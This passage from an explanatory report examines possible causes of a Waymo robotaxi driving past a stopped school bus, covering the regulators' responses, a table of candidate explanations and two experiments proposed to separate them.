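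The regulators haven't taken either side. NHTSA is concerned that such behaviour may increase the risk of a crash, and the NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations once it determines the probable cause.

### Evidence that would identify the cause

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Missing requirement | No written rule from before the event covers the scene, such as a bus whose signals are out of view |
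| Faulty implementation | A written rule required the taxi to stay, and its log shows that it had recognised the signals and moved anyway |
| Human error | The agent had a clear, current view of the signals, and other agents given the same view answer correctly |
| Fix never validated | Waymo has no test plan with pass criteria from before 5 November, and no comparison of violations per encounter before and after the update |

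NHTSA's questions of 3 December cover most of this. It asked how many times each taxi had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version was running in each incident, and for all test results and video of any remote assistance. It also asked for a synchronised view of what the taxi planned and what it predicted others would do. It didn't specifically ask how often remote assistance agents answer wrongly.

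The 12 January event may have more than one explanation, and two experiments would help separate them. Investigators could show the agent's video to twenty other agents who don't know the outcome. If nineteen recognise the active signals, the original agent probably made a mistake, but if half also answer "No", Waymo needs a better display or a better question. Engineers could also replay the taxi's log with the answer changed to "Yes". If the simulated taxi still drives past the bus, correcting the agents' answers won't be enough.
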